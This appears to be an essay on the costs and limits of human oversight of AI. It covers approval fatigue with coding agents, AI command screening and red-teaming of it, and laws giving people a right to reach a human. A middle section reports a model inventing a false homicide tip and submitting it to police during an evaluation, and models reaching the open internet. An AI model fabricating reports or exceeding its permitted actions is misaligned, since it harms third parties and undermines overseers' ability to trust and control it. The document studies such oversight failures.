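The best recent evidence on how people check AI agents comes from programming, because coding agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to the internet or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write, but only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

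Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users might hear about more problems and approve more actions, but a difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

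According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Others involved requests that gave the user too little information to judge them, such as one to run a setup script whose ordinary name gave no hint of the code inside.

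Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so users are not necessarily careless when they approve nearly all of them. But users evidently do reject proposals when they face one substantial decision instead of many small ones.

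Anthropic also tested how often people catch dangerous commands. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI system that screens commands blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

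Anthropic sells this system and used the results to explain why it was making the screening the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

Experienced users seem to replace some human review (approving individual actions) with human oversight (watching for trouble). According to notes on jc-aiwiki about an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users.

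### What a person adds to an AI

In the same experiment, human checks added little to the AI check. The AI missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the AI would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, against 89.0% for the AI alone.

The testers noticed about 15% of the commands that the AI caught, a higher share than of those it missed. People and AI therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked the most harmless. This overlap matters because firms often add a person in the hope that her mistakes will differ from the AI's.

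If an adjuster caught only 5% of the wrong refusals that got past an AI check, reviewing every refusal would be worth the cost to society only when more than 67% of them were wrong. An adjuster who studies a file for half an hour should do much better than a tester who clicks through requests. But an insurer may be getting little for its $20 if it assumes she catches 80% and never tests that assumption.

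A reviewer can also introduce mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. The adjuster corrects 40 of them, but she also overturns 5% of the 950 correct refusals, which adds about 48 mistakes. The insurer ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 50. If the AI improves until only ten refusals are wrong, she corrects eight and adds about 50 mistakes. At these rates, she improves accuracy only if the AI gets more than 5.9% of refusals wrong. The mistakes she adds favor the claimant, but other customers pay for them through their premiums.

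Seeing the AI's answer first can make a checker's judgment worse, as it did for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Catalini and colleagues also cite a model by Susan Athey and coauthors (2020) in which people put less effort into finding relevant information when an AI makes most of the decisions. A firm that needs that information may do better to let its staff decide, even if the AI predicts more accurately.

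### A false tip in the logs

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Its instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not ordinary form submissions, according to Anthropic's report of October 9, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

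Anthropic had a record of the tip from the start but did not find it for 72 days, until September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October and then found it in their own records, marked as spam. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

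A spam filter stopped the tip from wasting a detective's time, but it also kept anyone at the police department from noticing that something was wrong. Both organizations had stored the evidence, but nobody at either one gave it any attention for more than two months.

Having people read everything would not have been realistic. In another investigation, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which models under test had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about eight million hours to read them all, or a year's work for 4,000 employees. At $40 an hour, that would have cost about $320 million.

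After the false tip and similar incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. Catalini and colleagues likewise recommend that a firm limit AI work to what it can verify. Anthropic's pause applied only to its own tests, where stopping costs less than it would for a company with customers waiting.

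### Proofs that need little human checking

Human time does not limit every kind of verification. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

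People still have to check that the AI proved the right statement. If a Lean file defines a term too loosely, Lean may accept a correct proof of an easier theorem. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading the proof, and that time doesn't increase with the length of the proof.

Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that some work is easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs and protein folding, where checking an answer takes much less effort than finding or understanding it. They also classify any check a machine can do, such as an automated software test, as ordinary execution rather than human verification. This makes their claim about human time partly true by definition, since a check stops counting as verification once machines can do it. Researchers still need to measure how much work is left once machines have checked everything they can.

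An insurer may still have quite a lot left for people to check. Software can confirm that the policy was in force on the reported day of the leak and that the claim is below the limit, but it can't prove from stained floorboards that a pipe burst that day.

### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

Where no proof is possible, a firm can have a second AI review the first one's work. Suppose the first AI wrongly refuses 50 claims in every 1,000, and the second catches 89% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's system caught dangerous commands. About six wrong refusals would remain. But if 25 of the 50 occur because both systems misread stains in the same way, the second AI would miss all of those and about three of the others. Adding a third system that misreads stains in the same way would still leave at least 25.

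Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to be severe. In their model, the AI drifts away from what people intend much faster when another AI does the checking, but they assume the size of this effect rather than estimate it. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that firms should measure the overlap for people too.

A firm can reduce the overlap by having outsiders look for blind spots. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack its screening system, then used some of the successful attacks to improve it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved system caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

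An insurer could similarly pay plumbers to collect photographs of burst pipes that look like slow leaks. The plumbers' time would improve the check on every later claim, while half an hour of an adjuster's time improves the decision on only one claim.

### Sampling and escalation

Since people cannot check everything, Catalini and colleagues expect them to check samples. If adjusters can recognize every mistake and find none in 300 randomly chosen refusals, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its refusals are wrong. The reviews cost $6,000, or 60 cents per refusal for an insurer with 10,000 refusals a year. A sample can reveal that the AI has a problem, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the files that weren't reviewed.

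Risk-based escalation instead sends people the cases that seem most likely to be wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a 20-cent AI check flags 100 as doubtful, including 21 of the wrong ones. Adjusters catch 80% of the wrong refusals they review.

| What adjusters review | Cost | Wrong refusals caught | Claimants' losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 refusals | $20,000 | 24 | $14,400 |
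| A random 100 | $2,000 | 2.4 | $1,440 |
| The 100 that the AI flags | $2,200 | 16.8 | $10,080 |

Reviewing the flagged refusals prevents losses worth more than four times its cost, while the other two methods cost more than they prevent. But the AI doesn't flag errors it fails to detect, so the insurer also needs to check a small random sample of the unflagged refusals. If burst-pipe claims keep turning up in that sample, the flags are unreliable.

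In spring 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach that promised both low fatigue and high security, but found no commercial product that used it. By August, Anthropic was making something similar the default in Claude Code. Its system lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, the system returns to asking permission for each action.

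Letting the agent look for another way after a user refuses permission also carries a risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that the user may object to the purpose of the action, in which case a different route to the same result is no better.

### When the AI is the better judge

If AI becomes more accurate than adjusters on every kind of claim, human review will no longer be a good way to catch mistakes. Anthropic has already concluded that its AI reviews routine commands in Claude Code better than humans do, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

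One reply is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision. For a $600 claim, that could be the insurer, which can pay compensation whether or not an adjuster read the file. The policyholder may value that guarantee more than the signature of an adjuster who couldn't compensate him. A person is harder to replace where accountability means explaining a decision in public or losing a license.

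Another reply is that people should be able to contest a decision. A policyholder may know that his neighbor heard the pipe burst, and the AI's excellent record on other claims doesn't make up for evidence missing from his file. But a second AI could consider the neighbor's statement, perhaps better than a human adjuster would.

Disputes about the rule itself are harder to leave to AI. Suppose the pipe dripped for a month and then burst. The policy covers sudden damage but excludes seepage, and the insurer has told its AI to treat any earlier dripping as seepage. A more accurate AI will apply that instruction more consistently. To change it, the policyholder has to reach someone with the authority to decide that the insurer has misread its own policy. Catalini and colleagues likewise leave conflicts of values to people when no measurable goal can settle them.

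Both replies support human review of contested refusals more than a check of every refusal, and a review is also likely to catch more errors among contested refusals. If 20% of contested refusals are wrong, a $20 review that catches 80% of the errors saves the claimant an average of $96. An insurer that bears only $30 per wrong refusal saves an average of $4.80 from the same review, so it has little reason to offer one unless the law requires it.

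## Legal rights to a human, and who pays for them

An insurer that gains only $4.80 from a human review that costs $20 has no financial reason to offer one, but a law can require it to. The amount of human attention firms must supply under such a law depends on who may ask for a human reviewer, how many of them do, and how long the reviewer must spend on each case. The people who ask usually pay nothing.

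Suppose the insurer has 200,000 policyholders and refuses 10,000 claims a year. If everyone with a refused claim can have a free human review and 5% ask for one, the insurer pays $10,000 for 500 reviews, or five cents per policyholder. If AI agents requested a review of every refused claim, the reviews would cost $200,000, or $1 per policyholder, and keep two or three adjusters busy all year. The insurer would also have to pay the claims it had wrongly refused, but it already owed that money.

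Existing rights rarely guarantee half an hour of an adjuster's time, though. Some entitle a person only to a conversation or an explanation.

### California's right to reach a person

California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) applies to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide. When a Californian asks for a customer service agent during business hours, the firm must make a good-faith effort to connect him within 15 minutes or give him an appointment within one business day. After he reaches an agent, the firm must try not to keep him waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The firm also may not pass off a chatbot as a human.

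The human agent can be an employee, a contractor or another representative. The law does not specify where she must work, what she must know or what decisions she must be able to change. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators whether any live representative would be enough, or only one who could resolve the problem. The enacted definition includes anyone who provides direct customer service or technical support. A policyholder who calls about a refused claim for his kitchen floor may therefore reach someone who can only repeat the refusal.

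The law covers only services that customers pay for, and it excludes services, or parts of them, that have a free option and a paid upgrade. Someone locked out of a free email account has no right to a human agent. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about health care, including appointments, prior authorization and billing, so a patient who disputes a $3,000 hospital bill may get only a chatbot. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. Credit-reporting agencies are exempt, as are phone and water services that comply with certain existing state rules.

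Only public prosecutors, not customers, can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. How well these penalties deter firms depends on what counts as one violation, which the law does not define. Suppose a human agent costs $24 an hour and a call takes ten minutes, so ignoring a request for a human saves the firm $4. If every ignored request is a violation, a $10,000 penalty deters the firm if it has to pay for more than one in 2,500 ignored requests. If a court treats a whole year of ignored requests as one violation, a firm that ignores 50,000 of them saves $200,000 and pays at most $5,000.

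Prosecutors may also struggle to prove their case. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market research group, noted that the bill did not require firms to record their response times, and the final law doesn't either. A firm can also defend itself by showing that it used "commercially reasonable and practicable" standards designed to achieve compliance. Taxpayers pay for enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) puts the cost of a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour, so five hours in court would cost as much as the largest penalty for a first violation.

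The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The table compares the version that the Reason Foundation criticized in March with the final law, using the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

| | March 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
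| Phone service | Some firms must offer it | Firms without it on January 1, 2027 need not add it |
| Complaint process | Required | Not required |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Allowed | Not provided for |

### Whether the law is worth its cost

Supporters of AB 1609 argue that chatbots save firms money by wasting customers' time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes customers struggling with problems that an employee could solve in five minutes. Suppose a customer whose time is worth $40 an hour spends half an hour with a chatbot before giving up, and an employee would have solved his problem in ten minutes. The employee would have saved him 20 minutes, worth $13.33, at a cost of $4. The firm doesn't provide one because it would pay the $4 and the customer would get the benefit.

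In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) takes the harsher view that a firm that replaces a person with AI usually doesn't care whether the job is done well. That goes too far, since a chatbot that resets a password in ten seconds serves the customer better than a queue for a person does.

Supporters can also point to an Ipsos survey, cited in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. These figures do not show what customers would pay for a human. The Communications Workers of America's District 9, a union whose members include customer service workers, sponsored the bill. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes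 Assembly* (2026) quotes one of the union's leaders saying that technology should not harm consumers or workers. The law may do less for Californian workers than the union hopes, because firms can use contractors in other countries.

The opponents' main economic argument is about busy periods. According to the Reason Foundation, fluctuating demand is one of the primary reasons firms use chatbots, and a strict time limit would force them to employ more human agents instead. CalChamber warned that firms might have to staff for peak demand at all times.

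Suppose a firm is open ten hours a day and receives 60 requests an hour, except in the fifth hour, when it receives 240. It needs 40 human agents to take every call immediately in that hour. If it employs all 40 for the whole day at $24 an hour, each request costs $12.31. With appointments, 13 agents can answer everyone by the same time the next day, and each request costs $4. In practice the firm would need a few more agents because requests arrive less regularly, but appointments remove most of the cost of staffing for peaks. CalChamber had asked for such an option, though with a 48-hour limit.

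CalChamber also argued that time limits make agents hurry and stop firms from taking urgent calls first. The law limits waiting time rather than conversation length, but an agent who sees a queue building may still hurry. Appointments help firms take urgent calls first, because a bank can talk immediately to a customer whose card was stolen and call another customer back the next day about a change of address.

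The Reason Foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, whether a person or software solves them. This would suit a password reset, where the customer knows at once whether it worked. But an insurer could count a refused claim as solved when the policyholder stops writing to it, so a regulator would have to check a sample of refusals, which also takes human time.

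### European rights to an explanation or a new decision

The EU gives a narrower right to people who buy financial services online or by phone. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since June 19, 2026, covers firms that explain their products through chatbots or other automated tools. Before signing a contract, customers can speak to a person free of charge during business hours. After signing, they have this right only "in justified cases and without undue burden for the trader," such as when they renew the contract or run into major difficulties.

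The directive is meant to help customers understand what they are buying, so the human they reach doesn't need the power to change a decision. It doesn't cover financial services for which other EU laws already require explanations, and gives the law on insurance sales as an example. Someone buying home insurance would therefore probably have to rely on that law instead.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 19, 2025, according to the European Parliament. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) reports that Ireland signed its rules on July 3, 2026. These rules make it an offense for a trader to run a deceptive or manipulative website. A bank that hid the way to reach a person might be committing this offense.

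Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to what the policyholder wants. It restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes alone. Firms can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Cutter Consortium's *Explain Yourself* notes that the article also includes rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Requests are normally free, and the firm usually has a month to respond. Data protection authorities can fine firms up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and people can sue for compensation.

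For Article 22 to apply, the policyholder would have to show that refusing his $600 claim was significant enough, and that no person took a meaningful part in the refusal. The insurer has three ways to handle its 10,000 refusals. Genuine human review of all of them costs $200,000. Automating them and reviewing the 5% that people contest costs $10,000. Having an employee spend fifteen seconds approving each one costs about $1,700, and the insurer can then say that Article 22 doesn't apply, if no regulator looks closely.

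The EU's Court of Justice made such avoidance harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a firm can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention.

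Britain has already made it easier to automate decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let firms use software to make most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This concentrates human time on contested decisions, but it protects only people who realize that something went wrong and ask for a human.

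California's privacy regulator has taken a similar approach for lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Firms that let software replace human decision-making must comply by January 1, 2027. They must generally let people opt out of the automated decision, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the result.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses 3,000, and each human decision costs $20. If 10% of applicants opted out, the lender would pay $20,000 for human decisions. If 5% of refused applicants appealed, it would pay $3,000, so most lenders would probably choose to offer appeals rather than an opt-out. Unlike AB 1609, the rule requires a reviewer with real authority, but the rule doesn't cover insurance claims.

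### Supervision without a right to a review

Two other EU laws require human involvement without guaranteeing that a person will review any particular case. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain for free after a platform removes their post or account. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. Small platforms are exempt.

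Supervising a decision can take much less time than making one. An employee who supervises 400 decisions an hour has nine seconds for each, and the article sets no minimum time. A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a small fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, so a platform that spends too little on its own reviews may end up paying for outside ones. However, the platform does not have to accept the body's decision.

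Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system, and they must be aware of automation bias. The article gives the people affected by these systems no right they can claim. Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision.

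Article 14 also sets no limit on how many decisions one person can oversee, so an employer that screens 100,000 job applications with AI might assign one trained overseer or ten. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the oversight duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for damaged floors.

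| Law | Who can use it | How fast | What the human must be able to do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609 | Californian customers of large firms | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Talk to the customer | Public prosecutors |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Buyers of some financial services | During business hours | Explain the contract | National authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing significant decisions made by software alone | Usually one month | Reconsider the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
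| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of all but small platforms | No fixed deadline | Supervise decisions on complaints | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest platforms |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No individual | While the system is in use | Understand, override or stop the system | National authorities |

The European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal, so it does not yet give anyone an enforceable right to reach a person.

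### What firms do when the right costs them money

AB 1609 is not yet in force and the directive on financial services has applied for less than six months, so there is no good evidence of how firms respond to either. The wording of the laws and a few older cases show what firms could do.

The simplest response is to make people wait. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. A firm that makes every caller wait 14 minutes stays within California's limit, but if callers behave as they said they would, at least 84% of those who wanted a person will hang up before then.

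A customer could have his AI agent wait on hold for him, but AB 1609 defines a customer as a natural person and does not say whether a request for a human counts if his software makes it. If it does, the number of requests could rise sharply. If it doesn't, firms will need a way to tell people from software, and they will mistake some people for software.

A firm can also make the right hard to find. The June 2026 version of AB 1609 required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for an agent. The final version requires only a "simple" way, and a firm complies if customers can ask through commonly understood commands. A chatbot that transfers anyone who types "agent" would probably comply, even if it never mentions the option. Customers who don't know to type that word would keep rephrasing their question without reaching a person.

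There is better evidence that firms supply reviewers who add little. Cigna's 1.2-second refusals are one example. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. The Cigna and Uber examples became public through leaked documents and a lawsuit, so they do not show how common the practice is.

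Firms can pass the cost on to customers, as CalChamber predicts, although its letter gives no estimate. If an insurer with 200,000 customers receives 10,000 extra requests a year at $4 each, it has to raise annual premiums by an average of 20 cents to cover them. If it staffs for the peak all day, each request costs $12.31 and the increase is 62 cents. Customers who never call help pay for those who do. The increase would be larger for a firm whose customers spend little and call often.

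Some firms may withdraw a service instead. AB 1609 doesn't require a firm to offer any channel that it did not offer on January 1, 2027, so a firm that closes its phone line in December 2026 need not reopen it. The firm must still let customers reach a person promptly in some other way. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, which gives firms a reason to steer customers there. Internet Works, a trade group that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, expected the bill to push companies from AI tools toward static help pages and forums. But the law applies to large firms whether or not they use a chatbot.

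Other firms will try to make their AI good enough that few customers ask for a person. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a human into their customer service software, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes each transfer cheaper for firms that use Zendesk. But Zendesk earns more when its AI finishes the conversation, so it has a reason both to improve the AI's answers and to make it difficult to reach a human.

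A right to human review can also change which claims an insurer refuses. If every refusal led to a $20 review, the insurer would spend more by refusing a $15 claim than by paying it, even if the refusal was correct. Cigna used to pay small medical claims because examining them cost more than paying them. People with valid small claims would benefit, but others would learn that the insurer never disputes claims under $20 and would file false ones, which everyone's premiums would pay for.

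## Who loses access to a person, and what would keep it affordable

A right to a free human review helps people who are covered by the law and know to ask for one. Everyone else has to pay for a person's time, wait for it, or go without.

People on fixed incomes are priced out of human help because wages rise faster than pensions that only keep up with inflation. Public services have the same problem when their budgets only keep up with inflation. Suppose a city gives an advice office enough to pay for 10,000 hours of advisers' time a year at $40 an hour. If wages outpace inflation by 2% a year, the same grant in real terms buys about 6,700 hours after 20 years. Without any vote to cut its funding, an office that used to open five days a week can then open for only a little over three.

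Users of free services can't threaten to take their money elsewhere, and California's AB 1609 doesn't cover them. People with small disputes are not much better off. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. Four times, PayPal's chatbot offered to connect her to a person, she typed "Yes," and it repeated the offer.

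Elliott points out that if an algorithm had refused to cover her knee surgery, a growing number of states would have required a licensed person to approve the refusal. In January 2027, people in Colorado will gain a right to review by a trained person who can overturn the decision. But these laws apply to decisions that legislators consider significant or consequential, such as those about credit, housing and health care, so they don't cover a hacked account.

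An AI can be accurate on average and still fail nearly everyone with an unusual case. Suppose the policyholder's kitchen is on a houseboat, where the floor gets damp from below and a burst pipe leaves odd stains. The insurer may receive so few of these claims that it never notices its AI gets them wrong.

The houseboat owner is also worse off when other customers are content with the AI. An adjuster who works 2,000 hours a year costs the insurer $80,000 and can do 4,000 reviews, at $20 each. If only 500 customers a year still want a review and the insurer has no other work for her, each review costs $160. The insurer might then let her go and buy an occasional review from another firm, whose adjusters may never have seen a houseboat.

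Some people can't use a firm's AI channel or don't trust it. A man with a severe stutter may be unable to get past a voice system, and a woman may not want to describe a miscarriage to a chatbot. If they have to go through the AI to reach a person, they can lose access even when the firm still employs plenty of human staff.

### Human support as a paid extra

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, already sells access to a person. Its Meta One subscriptions for businesses and creators start at $14.99 a month, according to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026). Meta lists no human support at that price, or on its cheaper plans for individuals. The Advanced plan, which costs $49.99 a month according to The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time*, includes one chat a month with a human agent. The Expert plan includes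 five. Max subscribers can chat with an agent as often as they need and, every six months, talk to an adviser about what to post. Bell (2026), in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, puts the top of the range at $499.

A shop owner who upgrades from the $14.99 plan to Advanced only to get the chat pays $35 for it. If the person answering earns $24 an hour, a ten-minute chat costs $4 in wages. The upgrade also includes features such as more storage and links, so it is a better deal for someone who wants those too.

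Even people willing to pay may not get help. Meta requires subscribers to have an account that is "active and in good standing," so people it has suspended by mistake apparently can't buy the support that might restore their accounts. On a page about its older Meta Verified subscriptions, Meta also warns that support from agents may not be available to every subscriber.

Reuters reports that about 3.6 billion people use Meta's apps every day, and that Meta One had 15 million subscriptions and trials by September 2026. Many of those subscribers and trial users are presumably on plans without human support. If every daily user made one free ten-minute call a year, the human agents would cost $14.4 billion. If only one user in 100 called, they would cost $144 million. A company might reasonably offer free calls to people locked out of their accounts, but not to everyone with a minor question.

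Tax software companies have charged extra for human help for years. Intuit's TurboTax, for example, has more expensive versions in which a tax expert answers questions or prepares the whole return.

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish pay-later company Klarna, also expects human contact to be the "VIP experience" and AI to be the cheap service that everyone gets, Customer Experience Dive reports. He compares this to furniture, where factories made people appreciate handmade pieces more. But he also said that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one. He had made a similar promise in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If Klarna keeps that promise, the "VIP" service will not be reserved for select customers.

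Klarna recruits some of its human agents from among its own customers. They work remotely and part-time, like Uber drivers, according to CX Foundation (2026). This could keep human contact cheap, although these part-time agents may have no power to cancel a late fee. Low prices can also come from low pay. McGurk and Khachaturov note that women, migrants and lower-income workers do a disproportionate share of care work, and that they may not receive any premium charged for human care.

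### Who contests a refusal now

American health insurance provides some of the best figures on how often people contest refusals. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Insurers there refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these refusals, or one in 320. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals, so appeals reversed about one in 1,000 of all refusals.

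Appeals are more common when an insurer denies prior authorization, which is approval for treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans for people on Medicare, the public program for older and disabled Americans. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds 2025 figures from the largest insurers, including those that run Medicaid plans for people with low incomes.

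| Type of refusal | Year | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim after treatment, HealthCare.gov | 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | Not given | 67% |
| Prior authorization, Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | Not given | 47% |
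| Prior authorization, HealthCare.gov, largest insurers | 2025 | Not given | 43% |

The later Medicare Advantage figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, so the two figures do not show that appeals became less successful. More patients may soon face such decisions. KFF reports that in January 2026 the government began a six-state test of technology that handles prior authorization for additional services in traditional Medicare.

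A high success rate on appeal doesn't mean insurers get most refusals wrong, because patients and doctors may appeal only their strongest cases, and some appeals succeed by supplying a missing document. But in Medicare Advantage, about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged in 2024, while appeals reversed about 380,000. If an appeal would have reversed even one in five of the unchallenged refusals, patients missed out on about 730,000 approvals.

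Many people don't know that they can appeal an insurer's refusal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Refusals can also harm people's health. WHYY's *Most U.S. adults don’t know they can fight insurance denials* reports a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation, in which 47% of people with refusals said their health had worsened as a result.

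*Rationing by Inconvenience*, based on a survey of 1,340 American adults and 110 interviews, found that less affluent people and those who underestimated their chances of winning were significantly less likely to appeal a refusal. Black patients on Medicaid and people in worse health were less likely to win their appeals. Many people have to find time to appeal more than once. Scholars Strategy Network describes research in which 36% of respondents had received a refusal, and 59% of those had received several.

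Michal Horný, Alex Hoagland and colleagues studied 51,299 refused health insurance claims from 2017 to 2019 (UMass Amherst, *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials*, 2025). When a patient's household earned less than $50,000, the patient or provider was less likely to contest the refusal, and less likely to win. An earlier study by Horný and other coauthors found that insurers were 43% more likely to refuse preventive care claims from low-income patients than from high-income patients.

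The study found no link with education, but Healthcare Dive reports a survey in which people with less education were less likely to contest medical bills. This may be because a clinic can resubmit a refused claim regardless of the patient's education, while patients have to dispute their own bills. OR Manager (2025) reports that people contested about 25% of the refusals in Horný's data. Resubmissions probably also explain why that share is so high when formal appeals are so rare.

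An AI agent that works for the patient would therefore solve only part of the problem. *Variation in medical claim denials* finds that refusals affect safety-net providers most. These are clinics and hospitals that treat many poor patients. The paper cites a study in which appeals cost about half the revenue that insurers had refused to pay. Horný recommends that all insurers use the same billing codes, which would help such clinics avoid mistakes. He also recommends letting patients contest a claim online at any hour. Fewer billing mistakes would also leave fewer refusals for people to review.

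### People who never had a person

The same figures support the case for cheap AI. If patients appeal only one refusal in 320, few of them get a human review now, so few could lose one. Someone who can't afford a lawyer at $300 an hour is no worse off when the price rises to $400, and she gains a lot if an AI can explain her eviction notice for a few cents.

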